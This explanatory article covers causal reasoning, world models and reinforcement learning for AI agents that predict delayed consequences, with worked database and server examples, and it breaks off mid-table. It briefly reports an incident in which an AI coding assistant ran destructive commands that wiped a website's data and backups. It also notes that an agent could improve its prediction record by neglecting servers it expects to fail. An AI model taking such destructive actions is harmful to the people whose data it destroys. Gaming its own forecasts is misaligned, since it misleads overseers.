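# Causal reasoning and the prediction of long-term consequences of AI agents' actions

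## Actions, consequences, rewards and causal models

An AI agent is a program that observes some part of the world, acts on it, and uses the results to choose its next action. Some effects of its actions appear only after it has moved on to other work. Developers can deal with these effects by rewarding the agent for good results until it behaves well. They can also give it a model of what its actions cause, so that it predicts the effects before it acts. Since at least the early 1990s, AI researchers have disputed, in one form or another, whether such a model gives an agent better foresight than reward alone.

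Suppose an online shop keeps its invoices in a database table, and the owner asks a coding agent (a language model that writes code and runs commands) to replace an old column of account numbers with a new one. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database. The script adds the new column, copies the values across and drops the old column. It runs without error, the tests pass, and the owner has what she asked for. But the table also had a constraint, a rule the database enforces on every write, that allowed only one invoice per account number per month. According to the manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, dropping a column automatically drops the table constraints that involve it, so the migration removed this rule too. Eleven days later, a connection times out and the billing service repeats its request, as its programmers intended.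 The database would previously have rejected the second invoice, but now it stores it, and the shop charges a customer twice.

In two real accidents from 2026, the damage followed directly from a command. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration and wiped out a website's data and backups. In the other accident, recorded in the AI Incident Database, a migration command meant for a disposable test database ran on the production database instead. The harm from the lost constraint is harder to foresee because the database keeps working, and the harm appears only when the request is repeated.

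### Reward, value and how far ahead an agent looks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The state is everything about the shop's systems that matters for what happens next. The agent observes only part of it, such as the files it has opened and the output of its last command. An action is one command. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. In a language-model agent, the language model can itself serve as the policy (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. For a coding agent, the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a high total reward. Below, "reward-trained agent" means an agent whose behaviour comes from this process and which has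 no separate model that predicts what its actions do.

The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following policy $\pi$. It is a single number per state. A database without its constraint may well have a low value, but nothing in that number mentions invoices or repeated requests.

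How much the double charge counts at the moment of the migration depends on the delay and the discount factor $\gamma$. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Suppose the double charge reduces the reward by one unit and comes 200 steps after the migration. It then counts as a loss of 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.00004 at $\gamma = 0.95$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contains all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. For geometric discounting, this equals $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. With $\varepsilon$ at one per cent, the effective horizon is 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 90 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$. *A Model-Free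 Universal AI* (2026) notes that cutting off everything later changes the return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by at most $\varepsilon$.

The effective horizon measures how far into the future an agent's objective reaches. "Horizon" alone will mean the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the consequence to be predicted, which here is 200 steps or eleven days. An objective that reaches past the double charge gives the agent only a reason to avoid it. Besides discounting, short training episodes can also be an obstacle. If every episode ends when the tests pass, the double charge never produces a reward, so the agent could give the future full weight ($\gamma = 1$) and still learn nothing about the double charge.

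### Learning with and without a world model

The simplest form of reinforcement learning, called model-free learning, is trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, adjusts its policy and discards the experience, so each further improvement needs fresh experience. van Duijn and colleagues describe a natural way to need less of it, which is to keep the experience, use it to train a local model of the environment, and practise on that model, where mistakes do little harm. In the shop, an agent that learns about constraints purely by trial and error has to charge some customers twice before it can learn from reward not to.

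The stand-in is a world model, a learned predictor of what follows, given the current state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it by a probability distribution, which in shortened notation is

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a).$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the current state and action, $s'$ and $o'$ the next state and observation, $r$ the reward, and $\theta$ the learned parameters. Feeding the predicted state back in as the new current state gives a prediction two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Such a chain is a rollout, and its errors can grow with its length. Rollouts make lookahead possible, meaning that the agent predicts the outcome of several candidate actions before it chooses one. It could compare the original migration with a version that recreates the constraint on the new column. And where a value function yields a number, a rollout yields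 a course of events, which the owner could in principle read and object to. (Only in principle, since many world models predict in compressed codes that mean nothing to a human reader.)

### A causal model of the migration

A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and random variation. The table shows a causal model of the shop, with made-up figures and time measured in weeks.

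| Variable | Direct causes | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| $L$: load on the shop's systems | none in the model | half of all weeks are busy, half quiet |
| $M$: a migration drops the column | $L$ | staff prefer quiet weeks for migrations |
| $C$: the constraint is in force | $M$ | true unless the migration removed it |
| $R$: the billing service repeats a request | $L$ | happens in 10% of quiet weeks and 60% of busy ones |
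| $D$: the database stores a duplicate invoice | $C$, $R$ | happens if a request repeats and the constraint is gone |
| $H$: the shop charges a customer twice | $D$ | follows unless somebody notices first |

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. For example, $do(M = 1)$ replaces the mechanism for $M$ with the fixed value 1 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Each variable has its own mechanism so that a change to just one of them can represent an action.

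The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this framework. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels, from lowest to highest (association, intervention and counterfactual), and argues that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher level.

Association is about seeing. Suppose an analyst reads in the shop's logs that a migration dropped the column this week, and wants to know the probability of a duplicate invoice. If nine in ten such migrations ran in quiet weeks, the probability is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.15$.

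Intervention is about doing. The agent is about to run the migration now, whatever the load happens to be. How likely is a duplicate invoice if it does? The weights have to be those of the weeks themselves, no longer those of the weeks that staff chose:

$$P(D \mid do(M{=}1)) = \sum_{l} P(D \mid M{=}1, L{=}l)\,P(L{=}l) = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.35.$$

The risk is more than twice the 0.15 estimated from the logs alone, because the staff's caution made migrations look safer than they are. This calculation works only because the shop recorded its load. Otherwise, load would be a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome, and more years of logs would not correct the estimate.

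A counterfactual concerns one past case. The agent ran the migration, and on the eleventh day the shop charged a customer twice. Would it have done so had the agent kept the constraint? To answer, we infer from the duplicate invoice that a request did repeat in this case, hold that fact fixed, set $M$ to 0 and run the mechanisms forward. With the constraint in force, the database refuses the second copy and the customer pays once. Pearl points out that experiments cannot settle such questions, because nobody can treat a patient with a drug and then re-run the same patient without it. With software, a team can come close to re-running the case by restoring a snapshot of the database and replaying the logged requests, but it cannot return the customer and her bank to their earlier state.

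### Three agents, and why the line between them blurs

Three agents could be given the owner's request. The reward-trained agent has learned from rewards alone, and avoids dropping constraints if doing that or something similar lowered its reward in training. The agent with a world model has trained a predictor on recorded sequences of states and actions, and runs it step by step to predict what tends to follow a migration. The agent with a causal model uses something like the table above to compute what follows when it sets $M$ itself.

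A world model does not replace reward. Dreamer and MuZero, both described by Zidan and colleagues, use world models to optimise reward. Dreamer is a series of agents that learn their behaviour inside imagined rollouts. MuZero is a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules. Its model predicts only the quantities it needs for planning, so a version built for databases might have no recognisable representation of an invoice.

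An agent trained by reward may learn a causal model that nobody built into it, and there are proofs that sufficiently capable agents must. The distinction between learning from reward and having a causal model is even less clear for language-model agents. A coding agent is trained on database manuals and thousands of complaints about vanished constraints long before it receives any reward, so "reward alone" describes only its last stage of training.

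The border between world models and causal models is no sharper. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026), a conceptual paper, says that an ordinary world model approximates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and a causal one approximates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$. The difference matters when the records come from people who acted on information the records leave out, like the staff who waited for quiet weeks. The two expressions are equal when the recorded state contains everything that guided the choice of action, or when the agent gathered the data by acting at random. In those cases, an ordinary world model also predicts the effects of interventions.

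The remaining difference between a causal model and an ordinary world model is that the causal model is divided into separate mechanisms. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions in a footnote that a transition function with random noise as an input already has the form of a structural equation model, the formal kind of causal model. An ordinary world model amounts to a causal model with a single large mechanism. If the billing team switches off its automatic repeats, an agent with separate mechanisms can change the equation for $R$ and keep the rest, whereas an agent with a single mechanism probably has to learn the new situation from new data.

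### Brooks and Pearl

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic argument for doing without such models in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). He describes earlier robots, such as Shakey and the Cart, which built a model of their surroundings, planned a path inside it and then moved. They were very slow even in specially prepared rooms, and the Cart lost its position because the shadows moved with the sun. His own group at MIT built robots that kept no central model and consulted their sensors continuously. By his account, the first of them did better than the Cart on comparable tasks, with far less computation. He concluded that "the world is its own best model", and that complete internal models are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. His robots could still keep some internal state, so they were not purely reactive. He expected the approach to extend to all intelligence,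 including that of humans, but he called this an empirical question.

Brooks's examples are mobile robots, but his argument also applies to databases. *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, proposed databases and operating systems as test beds for agents. For the migration, Brooks's advice would be to run the script on a copy of the database and compare the constraints before and after, instead of trying to predict the result. This takes little effort and would probably have saved the shop from the double charge, because an agent that checks the constraints can see at once that one is missing. The double charge itself appears only eleven days later, and it would never appear in a copy that no real billing service connects to. Brooks's robots could correct a bad move within a fraction of a second, and his case is strongest where errors show up that fast and do little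 damage in the meantime.

Pearl, by contrast, holds that machine learning works almost entirely at the level of association, that this limits what it can do, and that human-level intelligence requires a model of reality like those used in causal inference. He writes that eagles took millions of years to evolve their superb eyes, while humans built telescopes within about a thousand. Humans could do this because they could manipulate a mental picture of their environment and ask what would happen if they changed it. In his judgement, no learning machine of 2018 could answer such questions about interventions it had not met before. For the shop, this means that an agent that has never seen this particular constraint disappear needs some representation of what the constraint was preventing.

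Pearl's argument is weaker against reward-trained agents than it first appears. He uses "model-free" for systems that fit patterns in observed data, whereas in reinforcement learning the term describes agents that act but learn without a world model. Pearl grants that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out their actions. An agent that has dropped a thousand constraints in training and experienced the results has the right kind of data to estimate the effects of $do(M = 1)$, at least in databases like the ones it trained on. The remaining dispute is therefore about actions and circumstances outside that experience, and about effects that appear too late to be observed in training.

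Pearl acknowledges that the causal model has a weakness there too. In his worked example, which has the same form as the sum over load above, the answer depends entirely on the assumptions in the diagram, which the data can neither confirm nor refute. If the agent's diagram leaves out the billing service, the agent will calculate that dropping the column is harmless.

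## Stating the question and checking whether the data can answer it

A prediction can fail before anybody draws a diagram or trains a model, because the question is too vague to have an answer or because the available records lack the information needed to answer it.

"Is it safe to restart this server?" is too vague. A usable question specifies an action, an alternative, an outcome and a time horizon, such as "If the agent restarts the server now instead of leaving it running, how does the chance of an outage in the next 24 hours change?" A predicted risk of 22% from restarting is not enough to choose between the two, since leaving the server running might carry a risk of 10% or 40%. The horizon alone can also change the answer. The shop's migration does no harm over a single day, because the double charge comes on the eleventh.

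The comparison can also be between policies. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2017) distinguishes policies that fix every action in advance (restart every night), policies that follow a rule about the history so far (restart when memory use passes 90%), and policies that leave part of the choice to chance. It helps to settle which kind the agent is considering, because the same records may be enough to evaluate one kind but not another.

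### Restarting a server

Suppose a company's logs record whether the operators restarted a server and whether an outage followed within a day. They do not record the load on the server, which is high half the time. Operators notice high load and restart in 90% of those cases, but in only 10% of low-load cases. Under high load, outages follow 40% of restarts and 60% of decisions not to restart. Under low load, the figures are 5% and 15%. In 2,000 cases, this gives:

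| Load (not in the logs) | Restarts | Outages after a restart | No restart | Outages without a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 360 | 100 | 60 |
| Low | 100 | 5 | 900 | 135 |
| Total (in the logs) | 1,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 195 |

An analyst with only the bottom row would conclude that restarts nearly double the risk. In probabilities, with $O$ for an outage, $R$ for a restart and $N$ for no restart, the calculation behind that row is

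$$P(\text{high} \mid R) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

$$P(O \mid R) = 0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.360 + 0.005 = 0.365$$

$$P(\text{high} \mid N) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

$$P(O \mid N) = 0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.060 + 0.135 = 0.195.$$

If the agent restarts every server, or none, its choice no longer depends on load, so high and low load each get their true weight of one half:

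$$P(O \mid do(R)) = 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.200 + 0.025 = 0.225$$

$$P(O \mid do(N)) = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.300 + 0.075 = 0.375.$$

Restarting every server lowers the risk from 37.5% to 22.5%. Restarts help under either load, and they look harmful only because operators mostly restart servers that are already at higher risk. As with the migration, someone who sees the action can use the figure from the logs to predict the risk, but that figure is wrong for an agent deciding whether to act.

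The second pair of sums needs the load, which the logs don't record. Imagine another company where load makes no difference, operators toss a coin to decide whether to restart, and a restart really does raise the risk from 19.5% to 36.5%. Its logs would have the same bottom row, so no method could distinguish the two companies using only the logs.

The logs do narrow the possible answers. Operators restarted in half the cases, and outages followed 36.5% of those restarts, which adds 18.25 percentage points to the risk of an outage if operators always restarted. We don't know how often outages would have followed restarts in the other half, so those cases could add anywhere from 0 to 50 points. The risk of always restarting is therefore between 18.25% and 68.25%. By the same reasoning, the risk of never restarting is between 9.75% and 59.75%. Because these ranges overlap, the logs don't determine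 which policy is better.

### When an ordinary predictor is enough

If the logs did record load, the agent could train a predictor with load and action as inputs. The predictor would output a 40% risk for a restart under high load, and the agent would face the same risk if it restarted a server under high load itself. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives the general conditions under which such a predictor needs no causal methods. The predictor must take the full relevant state and the action as inputs, no unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome, and the data must cover the actions and states in question.

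Epidemiologists have similar conditions under other names. Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action is as good as random. Positivity means that every action considered had some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. Epidemiologists add a third condition, consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of an action is the outcome the action would produce if the agent chose it. Kennedy notes that consistency fails when one case's treatment affects another case's outcome. This is a concern for "restart everywhere" because a restarting server's traffic may move to its neighbours, and the logs come from a time when half the neighbours were running.

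The surest way to satisfy the condition on hidden causes is for the agent to run its own randomised trial. If it tosses a coin for each server, half of its restarts fall under high load and half under low, whether or not anyone records the load. Out of 1,000 restarts, 200 outages follow under high load and 25 under low load, so the raw rate is already the correct 22.5%. The agent's ordinary, unrandomised choices can also qualify, provided that the logs keep everything that went into them. Developers can store a program's inputs in full. They cannot do this for an operator who heard a fan speed up or took a call from an angry customer. (The hidden causes return if a human approves each of the agent's commands, because the reasons for approval may not be on record.)

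Randomisation does not ensure that the other conditions hold. Randomly choosing between restarting and waiting provides no data about moving the database to another machine, and a trial on lightly loaded test servers covers few of the states that matter in production.

### Plans with several steps

An agent usually makes more than one decision. Suppose the logs also record load, and the operators decide every night whether to restart. A restart on the first night clears stuck processes and so lowers load on the second night, which influences both the second night's decision and its outages. The analyst should adjust for second-night load because it is a common cause of the second restart and the outage, but it is also an effect of the first restart. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this intermediate confounding and explains why the usual method of comparing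 cases with equal load fails. Holding load fixed blocks part of the first restart's effect and can also create a spurious link between that restart and the outcome.

James Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. Let $l_t$ be the recorded state just before action $a_t$, and $Y$ the outcome after $T$ steps. The expected outcome of carrying out the plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is

$$E[Y^{a_1,\dots,a_T}] = \sum_{l_1,\dots,l_T} E[Y \mid l_1,a_1,\dots,l_T,a_T] \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(l_t \mid l_1,a_1,\dots,l_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

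To compute this, we start from the states that actually occur, take the plan's first action, and look up how often each next state followed that action and that history. We repeat this for each later action in the plan, then average the outcomes over all the paths, weighting each path by its probability. The product does not include the operators' habits, $P(a_t \mid \text{history})$, because the plan replaces them. With a single step, the formula reduces to the sum for $do(R)$ above.

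Suppose that after a high-load night the load stays high with probability 0.5 if the operators restarted and 0.9 if they did not, and that after a low-load night it becomes high with probability 0.1 or 0.2. Outages on the second night depend on that night's load and action as before. For restarting on both nights, the formula gives

$$P(\text{high on night 2}) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

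$$P(O) = 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.155.$$

For restarting only on the second night, it gives

$$P(\text{high on night 2}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

$$P(O) = 0.55 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.05 = 0.2425.$$

So the first restart lowers the second night's risk by almost nine percentage points. An analyst who compares only cases with equal load on the second night would find no effect from the first restart, because it affects the risk only by changing that load.

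The formula also works for policies that react to events. The action at each step is then the one the policy prescribes for the history so far. If the policy is random, *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) averages over the probabilities of its actions. In practice, analysts fit a model to each factor in the formula and combine the results. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) does this for decisions about when to discharge patients from intensive care, and assumes that the mechanisms don't change over time.

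When an agent simulates a plan with a world model, each rollout is one random path through this formula. If the model predicts each next state from the history and the planned action, averaging many rollouts computes the same sum. The rollouts predict the plan's effect only if exchangeability holds at every step, so a single decision that depended on something unrecorded can bias every prediction after it.

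### Long plans and thin data

Coverage is harder to achieve for longer plans. If each step of a ten-step plan had a 10% chance in the logs, given what came before, the whole plan would appear in $0.1^{10}$ of histories, or one in ten billion. Even in a perfectly balanced experiment, two options at each of ten steps give 1,024 possible sequences, and Kennedy calculates that a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any of them below 1%. Real trials are less balanced. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (2019) reports that patients in the EAGeR trial departed from their treatment so often that the probability of following it throughout dropped close to zero after a moderate number of time points.

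The figure of one in ten billion overstates the problem if the state is simple. When tomorrow depends only on today's load and today's action, the agent can assemble a ten-night plan from single nights in different histories, as the two-night calculation did. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this helps. They consider an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, and data from a policy that somebody fixed in advance. In the worst case, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best over $H$ steps takes a number of recorded episodes that grows at least as fast as

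$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With only two load levels, the exponent stays at 1 however long the plan is. With two actions, 200 steps and more than 200 states, the numerator is $2^{200}$, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. An agent that can adjust its experiments as it learns needs only polynomially many episodes. Agents that learn by acting therefore have an advantage over agents that learn from logs, whichever kind of model they use. The bound describes the worst case, and an environment with useful structure may be far easier. But Xiao and colleagues warn against relying on encouraging benchmark results, which almost always come from data collected by a slightly noisy version of a near-optimal policy.

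Another option is to ask a more modest question. Kennedy proposes multiplying the odds of each action by a constant instead of fixing the action. An action that never occurred in some situation keeps its probability of zero there, so the method needs no positivity condition. Doubling the operators' odds of restarting raises their restart rate from 90% to 94.7% under high load and from 10% to 18.2% under low load. If the data include load, the agent can predict that this change would lower the outage rate from 28.0% to 27.1%. However, the prediction is only about a slightly different version of current practice. The method does not identify the best plan, and it cannot help an agent evaluate an action the operators never tried.

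### Causal confusion

Recording more variables to capture hidden causes can make a model perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a human. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the human closely in the recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until something else makes the car brake.

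They reproduced the effect in standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, the network with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better than the network without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues, in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded data better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove about half as far and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the mistake because the held-out data also come from the expert, and the light and the braking always go together until the network itself is driving.

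As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train a policy that can use any subset of the inputs, try out different subsets, and keep the one that earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert's answers to new queries. The first version bears on the dispute over reward because reward from the agent's own actions supplies the causal information that the recordings lack.

The problem persists in current robots. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained three recent robot models on a packing task that always began with two burgers on the table. The human demonstrator packed one burger and then the fries. When a test began with a single burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries, as though one remaining burger meant the first step was over. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found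 a related failure in a module that learns from human corrections to a robot's actions. In a small simulated test, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time without the module and 95% with it. Success fell to 40% when the module also received the robot's intended action as an input. The module could then cancel that action exactly, so it had to learn the whole task from a few corrections.

Fixes exist for particular cases. To suppress misleading visual cues, for instance, *CofactVLA* (2026) compares a robot's processing with and without its instruction. It reports a gain of 52.3 percentage points in success on real robots outside their training conditions. Guo and colleagues judge that no such fix has yet carried over from one instance of the problem to another.

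### An agent that takes its own actions as evidence

A model can predict recorded behaviour perfectly and still go wrong once it starts acting. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. Now the model chooses a box itself. It has no idea which is right, so it picks at random. If it then treats its own choice $a$ like one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with probability 1. The correct calculation leaves the two possible arrangements $\theta$ equally likely:

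$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same thing happens to a model that has learned to continue the operators' logs. Suppose it restarts a server for no reason. In the logs, 90% of restarts came with high load, so the model puts the chance of high load at 90% when it is still 50%. If the load level stays the same until the next decision, the model assigns another restart a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and a second restart would raise its estimate of high load to almost 99%. Each restart makes another more likely, although the model has no new information about the server.

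Ortega and colleagues simulated this with five slot machines and a model of an expert who usually played the best one. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several machines and moved towards the best one in all three. The six runs mainly illustrate the difference, and the mathematics does not depend on them.

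Hidden load causes both this failure and the misleading outage rates. The outage rates mislead an analyst who estimates an effect from other people's choices. This failure, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, comes from feeding a model's own output back to it as if somebody better informed had produced it. Language models are exposed to it because their earlier sentences become part of the text they continue. The error is small when the rest of the text makes the situation clear, but can be large when the situation is ambiguous. More demonstrations do not remove it. The learner needs either an expert who responds to the situations the learner's own actions lead to, or assumptions about what the expert knew.

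According to Ortega and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning avoids the error because it treats actions as choices made outside the model and learns only from their effects.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome in a way that makes the prediction appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and then treats only the patients predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

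An invented example shows why the usual check misses the harm. Suppose half of the patients have slow tumours and a 70% chance of survival with or without treatment. The other half have fast tumours and a 50% chance with treatment but 30% without. Accuracy is commonly measured by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 before the new policy to 0.70 after it, because patients with fast tumours now die more often and the model therefore separates survivors from non-survivors better.

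Calibration is a stricter check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The model would fail it here, since it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survive. But failing this check does not show that a model is harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment, either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only where treatment has no effect. Any model that improves decisions must therefore lose its calibration. Their results assume a single yes-or-no feature, a threshold for treatment, and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they may not hold in more complicated settings.

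A follow-up paper, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), describes what happens when developers retrain such a model. In its example, a hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one don't get the artificial lung and die, so the retrained model predicts 0% for the next such patient. The reverse happens with a model that warns of falling blood pressure. Doctors respond to the warning and the pressure holds, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

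An agent that predicts the consequences of its own actions is always in this position. If it stops maintaining the servers it expects to fail, they will fail, and its prediction record will improve. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising which hospital units use a model and comparing patients' outcomes, or predicting each patient's outcome under a stated treatment. The second approach can use the g-formula and needs data from randomised trials or records that include every important confounder.

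## Finding out what a reward-trained agent already knows

An agent that has learned only from rewards may already contain much of what its developers could learn from a causal model. If so, they could extract that knowledge instead of building a model from scratch. Several proofs show that agents with certain broad abilities must contain such knowledge, and researchers have found some of it inside trained networks. But the proofs do not cover every agent, and reward gives an agent no reason to learn some consequences.

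### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number measuring how well things turn out. Before the decision, somebody may intervene on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it, and the agent learns which intervention took place. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. The paper proves that if an agent has no regret under any such intervention, or any random mixture of them, its choices determine the causal model behind the task, including which variables directly affect which and with what probabilities. If the regret is small, the agent's choices determine an approximate model. The errors in that model grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links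 may be missing.

The proof works by offering the agent different mixtures of interventions and finding where its choice switches. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example whose numbers also fit an on-call agent, which decides each evening whether to send an engineer to the data centre. The agent scores 1 if it sends an engineer and an outage follows, or if it sends nobody and the night is quiet, and 0 otherwise. The night is quiet with probability 0.7 if the load is low and 0.1 if it is high. The agent chooses optimally, and we want to recover these two probabilities from its choices alone.

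We tell the agent that with probability $q$ we will set the load to low, and with probability $1-q$ we will cause an outage ourselves. Its expected scores are

$$\text{nobody: } 0.7q \qquad\qquad \text{engineer: } 0.3q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.7q.$$

At $q = 1$ the agent sends nobody, and at $q = 0$ it sends the engineer. As we lower $q$ from 1, it switches at $q = 5/7$, where the two scores are equal. If $p$ is the unknown probability, the scores are $pq$ for sending nobody and $1 - pq$ for sending the engineer. These are equal when $p = 1/(2q)$, so we can calculate $p = 0.7$ from the switching point without knowing it beforehand.

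If we set the load to high instead, the agent starts by sending the engineer, so we mix in nights on which we prevent any outage. It now switches at $q = 5/9$, which implies that the probability of an outage is 0.9 and that of a quiet night is 0.1. Setting the load changes the probability of a quiet night, so load must be a cause of outages. We then apply the procedure to the causes of load. An online explainer, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to keep its utility high whatever changes, an agent has to take account of the causes of utility, then of their causes, and so on.

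An agent that knew only that low load and quiet nights tend to coincide might switch in the wrong place, because a confounder could cause both. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret choices under such interventions. In simulations, they recovered approximate causal models from the choices of imperfect agents in 1,000 random environments, each with only two variables besides the decision and the utility.

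The theorem covers only variables that influence the utility. If the utility of the shop's coding agent depends only on passing tests, the agent can be perfect by the theorem's standard and know nothing about billing. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in which a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average, and so does not affect the agent's choices.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. In this example, sending an engineer in the evening does not change the likelihood of an outage, whereas restarting a server does. The theorem therefore does not cover the consequences of an agent's own actions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) lift this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents able to adapt to such changes must have learned the causal model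 even when their actions alter the environment. They apply the result to sequences of decisions under partial observation.

The method in their shorter paper requires an agent that always chooses perfectly, a known utility function, and advance knowledge of the variables immediately around the decision. It does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the action changes directly. For the migration, it could recover how a missing constraint and a repeated request lead to a double charge, but not how dropping the column affects the constraint. PostgreSQL's manual documents that link, but in most environments developers would want to learn an action's first effect from the agent.

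### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to reach many different goals in one environment with fixed rules. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see its current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable.

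Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent bets. Suppose a restart revives a frozen server 30% of the time. We give the agent a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button and then revive the server at most $r$ times in 20 attempts, or press a green button and then revive it more than $r$ times. Nothing the agent does after pressing the button changes the odds, so its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The chance of at most 5 successes is 42%, and the chance of at most 6 is 61%. A perfect agent therefore presses green for every $r$ up to 5 and red from 6 onwards, and the switch at 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.3. An imperfect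 agent may switch too early or too late, but using more attempts reduces the error. The proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small set of goals like these.

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.04, the formula gives the following limits on the error:

| True probability $P$ | Depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.10 |
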